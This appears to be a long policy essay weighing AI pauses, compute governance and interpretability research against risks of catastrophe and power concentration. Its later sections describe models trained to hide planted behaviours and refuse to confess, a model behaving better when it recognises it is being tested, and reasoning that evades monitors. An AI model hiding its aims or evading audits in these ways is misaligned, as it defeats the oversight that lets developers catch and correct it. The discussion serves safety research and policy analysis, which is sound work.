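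Enforcing a pause worldwide creates a different danger, because somebody has to monitor what the world's computers are doing. Bostrom lists the possibility that this leads to a strong control apparatus and a more totalitarian future. The less hardware a dangerous training run needs, the more intrusive the monitoring has to be. Inspectors can find a huge data centre fairly easily. But if better algorithms halved the required computing power every year, a run that needs 100,000 chips now would need only about 100 in ten years, and inspectors would have to watch ordinary office buildings. In Bostrom's extreme case, the pause lasts until dangerous models can run on consumer hardware and nobody can enforce it any longer.

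The surveillance objection is therefore a strong argument against a permanent ban on training, but only a weak one against a two-year halt. If the halt had a fixed expiry date, as the interim agreements behind Intelsat did, the monitoring would be easier to dismantle, although a government that found it useful against its opponents might try to keep it.

### Profiles of the four designs

Under Bostrom's assumed rates of safety progress, a pause at the right moment could reduce the risk of catastrophe more than a longer one that comes too early. Suppose that the risk starts at 20%. If it falls by 10% a year, a delay of 126 days cuts it by about 0.7 percentage points, and a delay of two years cuts it by 3.8. If the same 126 days come right after the arrival of AGI, when Bostrom assumes much faster progress, the cut is about 6 points. The rates are guesses, and in practice the delay from a waiting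 period would be spread over several models.

A permanent ban has another drawback that the other designs mostly avoid. If the best futures require superintelligence, a ban that lasted would rule them out. This could greatly reduce F, and if the remaining future were worth less than 0.1% of the best feasible one, the ban itself would count as a failure to survive in the SF model. On Bostrom's reading, even Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who want a global ban of unlimited duration, seem to favour building superintelligence eventually. In practice, a "permanent" law is one without an expiry date, and Congress can repeal it. The bigger worry is a ban enforced by an international system that nobody can remove.

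| Design | Survival effect | Trajectory effect |
|---|---|---|
| Unilateral delay | Probably positive but under one percentage point for the 2026 waiting periods; negative if a careless rival takes the lead. Low confidence. | Small. A lone company or country loses influence to its rivals, so the direction depends on who they are. Low confidence. |
| Conditional pause | Positive, perhaps several points if it begins when dangerous systems exist to study and tests reliably trigger it. Moderate confidence in the direction, low in the size. | Small to moderate, in either direction. Whoever sets the thresholds gains power, while a common ceiling lets weaker developers catch up. Low confidence. |
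| Verified international halt | Potentially the largest gain, because it can last for years without giving a rival the lead; negative if undetected cheating is common. Moderate confidence in the direction if verification works. | Possibly large, in either direction. Countries gain time to deliberate and share control, but may build lasting surveillance. Low confidence. |
| Permanent ban | Positive while enforcement works, then weaker as dangerous systems become cheaper to build; other threats remain. Low confidence. | Probably negative if the ban truly lasts, since it closes off very good futures and needs ever more intrusive enforcement; close to neutral if a later government repeals it. Moderate confidence in the direction. |

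## Governing computing power

A halt to AI development can hold only if each government can tell whether the others have stopped. The most practical thing to check is compute, the chips and data centres that developers use to train and run AI models. Governments also control compute to stay ahead of rivals, as the United States does by restricting sales of advanced chips to China. The two uses rely on many of the same tools, but verifying a halt mainly affects human survival, while preserving one country's lead mainly affects who shapes the long-run future.

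### Why chips are easier to control than software

*Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) made the first full case for governing AI through compute. Developers need data, algorithms and compute. Data and algorithms are information, so anybody with a copy can share them, and nobody can take back a published algorithm. Compute comes from chips, which are physical objects. Sellers can refuse to supply them, and inspectors can count them and look up how fast they are. They are also hard to hide, because a frontier model typically takes tens of thousands of them, in large data centres that use a lot of power.

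The supply chain is also extremely concentrated. When the paper came out, Nvidia had more than 90% of the market for designing data-centre GPUs, the processors that do most AI work. The Taiwanese company TSMC made the large majority of the most advanced AI chips, using lithography machines that only the Dutch company ASML makes. A rule that binds these three companies therefore covers most of the world's advanced AI chips.

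Chips can be counted, so an inspector can work out what a given stock of them could train. Nvidia's H100, which analysts use as a standard unit, performs at most about 10¹⁵ operations a second, and a developer might achieve 40% of that in training. At that rate, one chip performs about 3.5 × 10¹⁹ operations a day. A training run of 10²⁶ operations, a figure that appears in China's draft export controls, would therefore take about 2.9 million chip-days, or 29,000 chips running for 100 days. With 1,000 chips, it would take nearly eight years.

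Governing compute is much less effective once a model exists, because a single copy can run on relatively few chips and thieves can steal unpublished weights. Sastry and colleagues therefore argue that governments must regulate the development of frontier models as well as their use.

### How better algorithms weaken the case

Sastry and colleagues warned that progress in algorithms and hardware could make compute controls less effective, because developers would need fewer chips to reach a given level of ability. Some Chinese models seem to support this. Yu reports that Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, approached the performance of leading American systems with comparatively limited compute (*Chinese AI startup Moonshot dispute puts US-China AI cooperation at risk*, 2026). Another Chinese developer, Z.AI, says a new design lets its 750-billion-parameter model GLM-5.4 match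 models roughly three to four times its size (The Business Times, *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development*, 2026).

But Kimi K3 is poor evidence of what algorithms alone can achieve. Michael Kratsios, who directs the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, accused Moonshot of building it by distilling Anthropic's Fable model, according to ChinaTechNews.com's *Moonshot used banned Nvidia chips for Kimi K3* (2026). Distillation means training one model on the answers of a more capable one. If the accusation is true, Moonshot got part of the benefit of Anthropic's compute without paying for it. Kratsios also said that Moonshot had used restricted Nvidia chips, so it may have had more compute than it appeared to.

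Better algorithms make a ban on dangerous models harder to enforce. They do less to undermine a policy of staying ahead, because the company with the most chips can use them too and so keeps an advantage.

### Reporting thresholds

The mildest tool requires AI developers and cloud companies to tell a regulator about any training run that uses more than a set number of operations. The regulator can compare the two sets of reports, so a developer that rents its chips can't easily hide a run. The regulator can fine companies that don't report, but only those within its jurisdiction.

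A computing threshold fails when the number of operations used to train a model no longer reliably predicts how dangerous it is. Sastry and colleagues point out that a narrow model, such as one for military use, could be dangerous at a small scale. They recommend reviewing the controls periodically and exempting small-scale computing. These recommendations will conflict as algorithms improve, because a regulator who keeps lowering the threshold will eventually be regulating ordinary research.

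China's draft export controls of October 2026 don't rely only on the number of operations used to train a model. The draft adds 40 technologies to a list of prohibited and restricted exports, 23 of them in AI, according to Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026). The journalist 荣 (2026), in *跑不了了，中国“AI禁令”震动全球*, explains that a large model's core technology becomes restricted if the model used at least 10²⁶ training operations, has at least 2 trillion parameters, or ranks among the world's ten most capable models. The last condition matters for DeepSeek-V4-Pro, which ranks in the top ten but has only 1.6 trillion parameters.

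The draft controls don't cover DeepSeek's model, because they exempt technology that is already public and DeepSeek has published the weights. The draft also lets foreigners use Chinese models through apps and APIs. It mainly restricts selling the technology, licensing it abroad, or installing an unpublished restricted model on foreign computers. The commerce and science ministries would enforce it, and exporters must already register in advance, although the draft is still under consultation. These controls do little for human survival, since Chinese companies can still train any model they like at home. They are more likely to keep the best unpublished Chinese models under Chinese control.

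### Export controls and smuggling

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the US Commerce Department, decides which chip exports need a licence based on the chip's performance and destination. It has controlled exports of advanced AI chips since October 2022, and it tightened the rules a year later.

Buyers have found ways round them. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026), a report from a research group that tracks AI trends, estimates that smugglers brought the equivalent of 660,000 H100s into China by the end of 2025, with a 90% interval from 290,000 to 1.6 million. Epoch reached this figure by combining two methods:

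- The first starts from indictments and press investigations, which allege that nearly 300,000 H100-equivalents were diverted or went missing. Epoch allowed for false allegations and for smuggling that nobody detected, which gave a median of 530,000.
- The second multiplies the number of dealers in China by how many chips each one sells, then adds an allowance for buyers who don't use dealers. This gave 700,000.

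The two results aren't fully independent, since some of the same chips probably appear in both. The least certain input is the share of smuggling that gets detected, which Epoch puts between 10% and 80%, based partly on detection rates for tax evasion and corporate fraud. Customs data provide a separate check. According to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China. In December 2026, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told a Senate committee that he believes smugglers are getting computers with Nvidia chips into China (Mollman, 2026, *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security*).

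Epoch's figures imply that China obtained about 1.2 million H100-equivalents by legal import or domestic production, so smuggling increased its stock by about half. The United States still has far more hardware. Since 2022, 72% of the world's AI compute has gone to the United States and about 10% to China, including chips that China makes itself. Even if those figures missed every smuggled chip, counting the missing chips would raise China's share by only about three percentage points.

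China isn't close to replacing Nvidia. Epoch AI expects Huawei, the leading Chinese chip designer, to produce less than 4% as much AI compute as Nvidia in 2026, and perhaps around 1% by 2028 if it can't get foreign memory chips. Export controls leak badly, but they still seem to achieve much of what their supporters want in hardware. The Chinese model Kimi K3 suggests that the gap between models can be much smaller than the large gap in hardware.

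### Limits on remote access

Chinese companies can rent chips abroad instead of smuggling them. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* estimates that Chinese companies have access to about 2.8 million H100-equivalents, roughly an eighth of the world's total, and that most of this comes from domestic chips and foreign cloud services. Kratsios said that Moonshot had used Nvidia's GB300 chips in Thailand.

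An American rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 targets this practice. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), suppliers now need a licence if they know their advanced chips will go to a data centre that provides significant compute to companies headquartered in China, Macau or other countries under a US arms embargo. Compute is "significant" above a total processing performance of 12 million. This measure is a chip's speed, in trillions of operations a second, multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. An H100 scores about 15,800, so the limit equals about 760 H100s.

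On the earlier assumptions, 760 H100s would take more than ten years to complete a run of 10²⁶ operations. To finish in 100 days, a company would have to rent just under the limit in each of about 38 data centres. The rule adds up the chips in data centres that share resources over a network, so the company would also have to train one model across centres with no such links, which is very hard. An easier way round the rule is to rent through a front company with headquarters elsewhere. The requirement applies only if the supplier knows who the customer is, so BIS depends on suppliers to investigate their customers honestly.

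Data centres that already serve Chinese companies above the limit have 90 days, until mid-February 2027, to obtain a licence. Anonymous sources told The Business Times that Moonshot expects the time between its major releases to grow from six months to a year or more if it loses all foreign compute. Z.AI may have to postpone its next flagship model to the first quarter of 2027 or later. But that model was already behind schedule, partly because American companies have become better at preventing distillation, so the chip rule would not be the only cause of the delay.

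The rule also requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, but exempts qualifying American companies that operate there. So besides slowing Chinese developers, it gives American companies an advantage over local ones in those countries.

### Location checks on chips

Verifying chips' locations would make smuggling much harder. One method is to send a chip a message from a trusted server and time the reply. No signal travels faster than light, so a chip that replies within 10 milliseconds must be within 1,500 km of the server. A chip in Guangzhou, about 2,600 km from Singapore, couldn't reply that quickly to a server in Singapore.

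Huang told senators that Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence system helps locate chips and detect smuggling. Until such systems are widespread, the alternative is to inspect in person. Megaspeed, a Singaporean cloud company, had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips, according to press reports cited by Epoch AI, but Nvidia's inspections found servers equivalent to only about 86,000. Huang testified that Nvidia stopped selling to Megaspeed in June 2025 because the company seemed unwilling to let inspectors see some of its boxes. He also said he believed that Megaspeed had not diverted chips to China.

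A location check can't show who is using a chip, so it does nothing about remote access. Smugglers can also disconnect a chip or tamper with it. If chips keep working after they stop responding, a failed check only alerts the manufacturer to a problem. The company that currently runs the checks also profits from selling more chips. A government agency could run the checks instead, or at least audit the results.

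### Verifying an international agreement

To verify a joint slowdown, inspectors would have to account for nearly all the world's advanced chips and find out what the largest groups of them were being used for. Sastry and colleagues describe several tools that could together do this. Chip factories would enter each new chip in an international registry, and inspectors would compare the registry with what they found in data centres. Monitoring equipment would confirm that nobody was using the chips for a forbidden training run, ideally without revealing private data or trade secrets. Hardware could also block large training runs unless several parties approved them.

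The signatories would have to enforce the agreement themselves, by acting against companies on their own territory and threatening to resume development if another country cheated. Some of the tools don't exist yet, and Sastry and colleagues say that certain ideas need fundamental research first. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025), a research agenda from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), calls for governments to build the capacity for a global halt, but still treats it as an open question how to make sure that nobody uses known chips to violate the halt.

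Smuggling is a more serious problem for an agreement on computing power than for export controls. Losing 3% of the world's chips barely changes who is ahead, but a government that secretly gathered 660,000 H100-equivalents in one place could complete a 10²⁶-operation run in less than five days. In practice, the smuggled chips are scattered among many buyers, and reselling them is legal within China. The Chinese government could probably find most of them if it wanted to keep an agreement, but if it wanted to cheat, it would have a large stock of chips missing from American records.

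Verification has the clearest effect on human survival of any compute policy, because the largest gains from a pause depend on it. Its effect on the long-run future is smaller and harder to predict. A joint slowdown gives several countries time to bargain while none of them is far ahead, but the monitoring could continue after it is no longer needed and be used for surveillance.

### What an American lead does for survival

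An American lead makes catastrophe less likely mainly if the United States uses the extra time for safety work. For example, if export controls widened the lead by six months and the risk of catastrophe started at 20%, using all six months for safety work would cut the risk by about one percentage point, at the 10% annual rate of safety progress that Bostrom assumed. If the chance that the United States would do this is only one in three, the expected reduction is a third of a point. A similar increase in risk from a more hostile race would cancel it.

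The American government has not promised to use the time to slow AI development. BIS (2026) presents the remote-access rule as a way to stop companies getting round existing restrictions and does not mention a slowdown. Even a government that wanted to slow down could fit only short delays, such as Amodei's waiting periods, into a lead of several months.

Export controls could make a joint halt easier or harder. A country that is behind has more to gain from a halt, so the controls may make China more willing to negotiate, but they also give the leading country less reason to agree. They also create distrust. Yu reports rising tension between the United States and China over Moonshot's alleged distillation and use of restricted chips. But export controls give companies a reason to develop location checks, which a treaty could later use if China trusts them and Huawei's chips have them too.

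MIRI's agenda compares a coordinated halt with a national project in which the US government races to build advanced AI and control it worldwide. It rates the national project as high-risk for loss of control, war and harmful lock-in, and low-risk only for misuse. It rates the halt as low-risk for loss of control, misuse and war, and medium-risk for lock-in. These ratings are judgements by a team that already considers loss of control the default outcome of building superintelligence soon. Someone who thinks alignment is easier should rate the national project's risk of loss of control lower, but would still have to worry about lock-in.

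### Whether democratic leadership improves the future

The best trajectory argument for export controls is that somebody will lead in advanced AI, and a democracy is a better leader than an autocracy. Voters can remove a bad government, courts can overrule it and journalists can criticise it, so a democracy has more chances to correct its mistakes before they become permanent. In his essay for Forethought, MacAskill accepts the need to stop autocracies from dominating the world after AGI, and lists targeted export controls as one way to do it.

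But MacAskill also argues that democracies could become autocratic once governments no longer need human workers or soldiers. Governments today need enough people willing to work, fight and pay taxes, and AI could do most of this instead. If he is right, a country that is democratic when it takes the lead may have become autocratic by the time the lead matters most.

Export controls make it less likely that an authoritarian rival will dominate, and more likely that one country will dominate unchecked. If these outcomes are equally bad, the controls improve the trajectory only when they reduce the first risk by more than they increase the second. Somebody who thinks an unchecked American government would be half as bad as an unchecked Chinese one would accept up to two percentage points of added risk of American dominance for every point removed from the risk of Chinese dominance. Neither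 probability is known even roughly, so whether the controls improve the trajectory depends heavily on what stops the leading country from abusing its position.

One safeguard is to divide power within the leading country, for example among several companies. According to Epoch AI, Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle held about 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. Having five owners is much better than having one, but ownership is becoming more concentrated. MacAskill would also avoid merging the companies' chips once an intelligence explosion has begun, because that would quickly give the largest training runs about three times as much compute.

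Dividing power among several companies makes a slowdown harder. If five American companies are racing each other, none of them can pause for six months without falling behind the others, even if the country has a six-month lead. The government would need a rule that binds them all, such as a common waiting period, and enough independent oversight to keep the agency in charge from gaining unchecked power itself. The country could then use its lead to work on safety without handing control to a single project.

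### Sharing control with other countries

China might also agree to let the United States lead. Under MacAskill's proposal, the United States would promise to respect Chinese sovereignty and to share power and benefits after building superintelligence. Both sides would verify compliance by tracking compute or AI researchers. He argues that 80% of a very large pie is much better than an 80% chance of the whole pie and a 20% chance of nothing. The two have the same expected size, so the argument depends on the last fifth being worth much less than the rest. This seems reasonable if superintelligence brings enormous abundance, though leaders who want dominance for its own sake might disagree.

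The deal is weakest after the United States wins the race to superintelligence. Chip inspections can show whether China has kept its promise not to race, but they can't force the United States to keep its promise to share. China would want guarantees that still worked when it was much weaker than the United States.

A multilateral project to build AGI would involve other countries before it succeeds, and could give them seats on the governing board and joint control over the largest training runs. MacAskill considers a project that includes China extremely infeasible in the current political climate, but notes that Britain and France became allies in the early 1900s after centuries of war. A project without China would be easier to set up, and might keep a strong lead while making more credible promises than the United States could alone. It would still leave a single organisation in control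 of the most powerful technology. Whether it improves the long-run trajectory depends on whether members keep real power to block decisions or end up as junior partners of the country that supplies most of the chips.

MacAskill also suggests strengthening the countries that supply the leader. Taiwan, the Netherlands, South Korea and Japan host essential or nearly essential parts of the chip industry. New factories and lithography machines take a long time to build, so these countries would have considerable bargaining power early in an intelligence explosion. They could increase it by building data centres and factories for the most advanced chips. In exchange for continued supplies, they could demand a share in decisions about superintelligence, or safety conditions on its development.

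Withholding new chips doesn't stop the leading country from using the ones it already has. MacAskill acknowledges that software improvements alone might produce massive gains in AI, and the suppliers' bargaining power could then disappear within months. The United States also has bargaining power over the suppliers, since it claims worldwide authority over advanced chips that foreign companies make with American technology. Epoch AI estimates that China is 2.7 times as exposed to semiconductor supply shocks as the United States, so a general cut in chip supplies would hurt the wrong country more. The suppliers would need to cut off the leader specifically, and to agree among themselves before the leader could make a separate deal with one of them.

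| Compute policy | Survival effect | Trajectory effect |
|---|---|---|
| Verification of a joint slowdown | Positive, and potentially several percentage points if it makes a long halt possible. Moderate confidence in the direction, low in the size. | Probably small and positive while several countries share control; negative if the monitoring becomes permanent. Low confidence. |
| Export controls that preserve an American lead | Probably within a point of zero. Positive if the leader slows down, negative if the controls mainly intensify the race. Low confidence. | Potentially large, in either direction. Better if power stays divided within the country, worse if one company or the government escapes all checks. Low confidence. |
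| Multilateral project | Positive if it replaces a race, negative if a rival project forms in response. Low confidence. | Probably better than a single-country project if members can block decisions. Moderate confidence in that comparison. |
| More power for supply-chain countries | Small, in either direction, depending on whether they demand safety or faster access. Low confidence. | Probably positive but modest, and possibly short-lived. Moderate confidence in the direction. |

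## Interpretability research

Interpretability researchers study the computations inside a model, as well as its answers, to try to find out what the model will try to do. Inspectors can't learn this by counting chips, though they can estimate how large a training run is. A language model converts each token (a word or part of a word) into a list of numbers called activations, then transforms the list in one layer after another until it can predict the next token. Anyone who runs the model on their own computer can see these numbers, as Astral Codex Ten's *The Story So Far* explains, but working out what they mean is hard because developers train a model on data instead of writing its rules themselves.

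The main hope for interpretability as a safety tool is that it can find hidden aims in models. A model that behaves well only until it gets a chance to take power may give the same answers as a model whose aim is to help, but the computations behind those answers should differ somewhere.

### Sparse autoencoders

Neurons, the obvious thing to study, are units inside a model's layers that respond strongly to some inputs and weakly to others. Anthropic (2023) pointed out that many neurons respond to mixtures of seemingly unrelated things. One neuron in an image model responded to both cats' faces and the fronts of cars. The leading explanation was that models represent more concepts than they have neurons, so each concept corresponds to a pattern across many neurons. Researchers call these patterns features.

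A sparse autoencoder is a second network that tries to recover these features. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, trained several on Gemma-2-2B, a small Google model. The method works as follows:

1. Researchers run a large amount of text through the model and record the activations at one layer. In this case, each token gives a list x of 2,304 numbers.
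2. An encoder turns x into a much longer list z. It has 73,728 entries, one for each candidate feature, and nearly all of them are zero.
3. A decoder gives each feature its own direction d and rebuilds the activations as x̂ = z₁d₁ + z₂d₂ + …, plus a constant.
4. Training adjusts the encoder and decoder to minimise ‖x − x̂‖² + λ(z₁ + z₂ + …). The first term measures the error in the rebuilt activations. The second penalises heavy use of features, and λ sets the balance between the two.
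5. Researchers read the texts that activate a feature most strongly and give it a label, such as "legal terminology". They can check the label by strengthening or removing the feature and seeing how the model's output changes.

If a feature for deceiving the user became active while the model wrote an innocent-looking answer, its developer would have a reason to investigate.

An autoencoder can rebuild activations well without finding the right features. Korznikov and colleagues showed this by creating artificial activations whose true features they knew. Each activation was a list of 100 numbers that combined about 20 of 3,200 features, some much more common than others. All four leading designs they tested accounted for about 71% of the variation in the activations, but three recovered only 7–9% of the features and the best recovered 43%. The autoencoders found the most common features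 and missed nearly all the rare ones. This matters for safety because a hidden aim may affect a model's behaviour only rarely.

Using real activations, researchers compared ordinary autoencoders with versions in which they fixed some parts at random values or kept them close to random. These versions scored almost as well, for example 0.87 compared with 0.90 on an automated test of interpretability. The result for the loosest version is weaker evidence against ordinary autoencoders, because that version let each direction turn by up to 37 degrees from its random starting point and so could still learn a good deal.

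Simpler methods often do just as well. A linear probe learns a weighted sum of activations that separates examples people have labelled, such as harmful and harmless requests. Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested probes and sparse autoencoders on detecting harmful intent in requests unlike the training examples, and the probes did better. Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, also matched several apparent successes of autoencoders with simple alternatives. However, a probe can detect only what somebody has thought to label, so it is much less useful for finding an aim that nobody suspects.

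In December 2025, DeepMind's interpretability team announced that it had stopped pursuing the complete reverse-engineering of neural networks. The team explains in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* that this goal still seemed far out of reach. The team had also spent much of 2024 improving autoencoders' scores on measures that revealed little about their usefulness. It now prefers tasks that have a measurable result and bear directly on making advanced AI go well. Neel Nanda, a member of the team and a founder of the field, told Robert Wiblin in an interview that the most ambitious vision of interpretability is probably dead. Anthropic's team has made a similar change and now focuses more on work likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months, according to *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026).

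One commenter on DeepMind's post objected that great discoveries come from open-ended curiosity, and that Newton and Darwin could not have planned how their theories would change the world. Another replied that the vast majority of progress comes from small improvements. The best approach depends partly on how soon dangerous AI arrives. If it is two years away, research that takes ten years to produce results will come too late, but a long international halt to AI development would make the ambitious approach much more attractive.

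### The return to neurons

In autumn 2026, several researchers argued that the field had given up on neurons too early. A neuron has two "poles" because its positive and negative activations can mean different things. *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (Cammarata, 2026) estimates that about 90% of neuron poles in the open model Qwen3-32B have one main job, about 7% have two related jobs, and only 2–4% remain unexplained. In 2023, a project that Cammarata started at OpenAI could interpret only about 1.7% of neurons in the model it studied.

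Cammarata, who works at the interpretability company Goodfire, thinks that many neurons only seem to mix unrelated concepts, because each new pattern a neuron learns during training grows out of an earlier one. One neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and then "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". The 90% figure comes from preliminary audits, and Cammarata warns that it depends on what counts as one job and on how many weak activations the auditor includes.

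*Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) provides more detailed evidence from another open model. The researchers found that switching off the weakest 92.2% of the neuron activations they studied raised the model's prediction error by only 2.9%. They also had AI agents write short descriptions of neurons. A second model used these descriptions to predict whether a neuron would fire on a passage, and was right 95% of the time. This test was fairly easy because the comparison passages were random, and most random text is unrelated to any given neuron.

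inneratom-ai (2026), in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, tested 23 open models to see how many neurons each one needs to keep the rise in error to 2.9%. Larger models need a smaller share of their neurons but a larger number. In Google's Gemma 3 family, the number rises from about 14,000 per token in the smallest model to 286,000 in the largest. So even if every neuron has a clear job, the whole computation may be far too big for a person to follow. AI systems would have to do most of the reading, and developers would need some reason to trust them.

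In the Anthropic study *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) looked at what neurons contribute to a model's output as well as what makes them fire. A neuron multiplies its activation by a fixed list of numbers and adds the result to the model's running computation. One neuron in a Llama model adds the name "John" for two unrelated subjects, the password cracker John the Ripper and the author of the fourth Gospel. Shone and Dunlap found that neurons contribute two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled.

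They read these contributions with the Jacobian lens, which translates a model's intermediate activations into concepts. The technique is still changing quickly. In *Circuits Updates*, Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026) reported a version that finds the intermediate steps in a model's reasoning more reliably, partly because it discards noisy measurements.

All these neuron results come from open models. In *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, testingthewaters (2026) expects at least some of the work to carry over to AI companies' unpublished designs, but notes that outsiders can't check. The post also says that one original purpose of interpretability was to anticipate problems nobody has yet seen. A description that fits a neuron's behaviour on ordinary text may not fit in an unfamiliar situation, where a model's hidden aim is most likely to matter.

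### From a hidden aim to a safer decision

Interpretability can prevent a catastrophe if the model represents its hidden aim in a readable form, a tool finds it, the developer believes the result, and the developer acts on it. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose each step has a 70% chance of success once the previous one has succeeded. The whole chain then works about 24% of the time. If there is a 10% chance that a model with a hidden aim will cause an existential catastrophe that no other safeguard would prevent, interpretability raises S by 2.4 percentage points. Because every step must succeed, halving the tool's chance of finding the aim to 35% also halves the gain, to 1.2 points.

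Shone and Dunlap found that a model's knowledge of a fact is usually spread across many neurons, but that these neurons generally represent concepts related to the fact. If a model's aims work the same way, researchers may be able to read them. But an aim could be harder to find than a fact, because it might arise only in certain situations or consist of many small tendencies that look harmless individually.

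Researchers study the second step with auditing games, in which they train a hidden trait into a model and see whether an auditor can find it. Anthropic ran one in 2025, asking several teams to find a model's hidden objective. Most teams succeeded, but they used other methods as well as interpretability, such as searching the training data, so their success doesn't show how much interpretability contributed.

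*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) later compared the methods directly. The researchers planted one of 14 behaviours, such as flattery or a secret loyalty to a country, in each of 56 models. They trained half of the models on documents describing the behaviour and half on example conversations, then trained them all not to confess. An AI agent, Claude Haiku 4.5, investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools. It could make ten guesses, and the researchers counted a success if any was right.

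With ordinary chat alone, the agent succeeded 35.5% of the time. The best tool, which doesn't look inside the model, raised this to 58.0% by having another AI system write many varied openings for the model to continue as plain text. Interpretability tools raised average success on the easiest models from 40.2% to 46.9%, but often lowered success on models with stronger training against confession. Sparse autoencoders helped little on any kind of model. Sometimes a tool produced useful evidence, but the agent ignored it, failed to separate it from noise, or failed to work out what it implied. A stronger auditor might do better, since Claude Haiku 4.5 is a small model by late 2026 standards.

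Newer work is more encouraging. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, found that comparing a model's neurons before and after extra training helps an auditor find hidden behaviours. But the behaviours in all these games are planted, and *Would this change your answer?* (2026) points out that nobody knows whether a tool that finds planted behaviours will also find ones that arise naturally.

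The best reason to keep working on interpretability is that the alternatives may get worse. *How to train your model organism* (2026) found that auditors who study only a model's outputs do better when the model mentions its bias in its written reasoning (correlation 0.79). But Lindsey reports that Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and OpenAI has found that GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning is harder to monitor than its predecessor's. If this trend continues, methods that read activations could become necessary, even though good questioning now works better.

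Interpretability has already corrected at least one misleading safety result. Claude Sonnet 4.5 showed no misalignment in Anthropic's tests, partly because it had become better at recognising when it was being tested. Researchers found a direction in its activations that represented this awareness and subtracted it, and the rate of misaligned behaviour rose to roughly 8%. *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, a talk by the DeepMind team, presents this case as an important influence on the team's change of approach. Subtracting a direction can disturb a model in other ways, so some of the 8% may be a side effect, but the original result of zero was clearly too reassuring.

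Developers also have good reasons to doubt what a tool finds. In one experiment, neuroscientists showed photographs of people to a dead salmon in a brain scanner, and a standard analysis found apparent signs that it was responding to the people's emotions. Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues (2025) warn in *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* that several popular methods similarly give plausible explanations of untrained neural networks. A developer who has seen such false alarms may dismiss a real warning, especially if taking it seriously would delay a profitable product.

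Even a developer who acts may fail to solve the problem. Shone and Dunlap tested methods for making a model forget hazardous knowledge, and most seemed to hide the knowledge instead of removing it. Sheshadri and colleagues likewise trained models to stop confessing to a behaviour, but the behaviour remained. Retraining a model until the warning disappears could therefore leave its aim unchanged and make it harder to catch.

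### False confidence and faster AI progress

Interpretability could increase the risk of catastrophe if developers trust it too much. Suppose that a model has a 20% chance of a dangerous hidden aim, and that an audit detects such aims 58% of the time and never raises a false alarm. After a clean result, the chance of a hidden aim is still

(0.20 × 0.42) / (0.20 × 0.42 + 0.80) ≈ 9.5%.

If the audit detects only 20% of naturally occurring aims, the true figure is nearly 17%, but a developer relying on the results for planted aims would still believe it was 9.5%. The developer might then give the model control of systems that it would otherwise have withheld.

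The remedy is to measure how often audits fail and report that rate with every clean result. Méloux and colleagues recommend testing each explanation against specific alternatives and stating how uncertain it is. This would make overconfidence less likely, but no statistical method can fix an audit whose test cases are easier than real cases.

A second objection is that researchers who understand models better can also build more capable ones. One commenter on DeepMind's post noted that curiosity about how intelligence works helped drive AI progress. Cammarata's research gives this worry some support because changes to image networks that helped their deeper layers learn also made them easier to interpret. The Information's *The Controversial AI Interpretability Research that Caught Sam Altman's Eye* reports that OpenAI discussed acquiring Goodfire or partnering with it, and that Altman was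 particularly interested in Cammarata's work. Altman may want it for safety, capabilities, or both.

Interpretability research has probably done little to advance AI capabilities so far, since its tools often lose to simple methods in safety tests. With a starting risk of 20% and the 10% annual rate of safety progress that Bostrom assumed, interpretability would have to bring dangerous AI forward by about seven months to cancel a gain of 1.2 points in S. The objection will become more serious if the tools improve enough for engineers to redesign models with them.

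### Who gets to read and edit a model's aims

Better interpretability gives more power to whoever controls a model, because it helps them check and change the model's goals. Whether this improves the long-run future depends on how they use that power. MacAskill's Forethought essay *How to Make the Future Better* distinguishes several approaches to AI safety. One is to give an AI good values, so that it aims to do good. Another is to make it corrigible, so that it lets certain people correct or stop it, whatever its other goals. A third is control, which means preventing an AI from doing harm even if it tries.

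Whether a corrigible AI does good or harm depends on the people it obeys. Human soldiers and officials sometimes refuse to carry out cruel orders, which limits what a dictator can do. A dictator with good interpretability tools could look for similar scruples in AI soldiers and remove them. Shone and Dunlap found that they could steer models with individual neurons about as well as with trained methods, and this technique can be used for harmful purposes as well as good ones.

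Developers don't need interpretability to change a model's aims. Sheshadri and colleagues planted behaviours, including secret loyalties, by training some models on 3,000 example conversations mixed with 3,000 ordinary ones. But interpretability could give developers confidence that the training worked. A ruler who can't be sure that AI soldiers will obey may hesitate to replace human soldiers with them, and reliable interpretability tools would remove that reason to hesitate.

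MacAskill gives two reasons to put more weight on good values. If humans stay in control, they will probably rely on AI advice, and an AI adviser with good character could push back against a leader's worst ideas. If AI takes over, an AI that cares about humanity to some degree might leave people a flourishing society on Earth and make good use of resources in space. The first benefit would raise F, and the second would make a takeover less bad.

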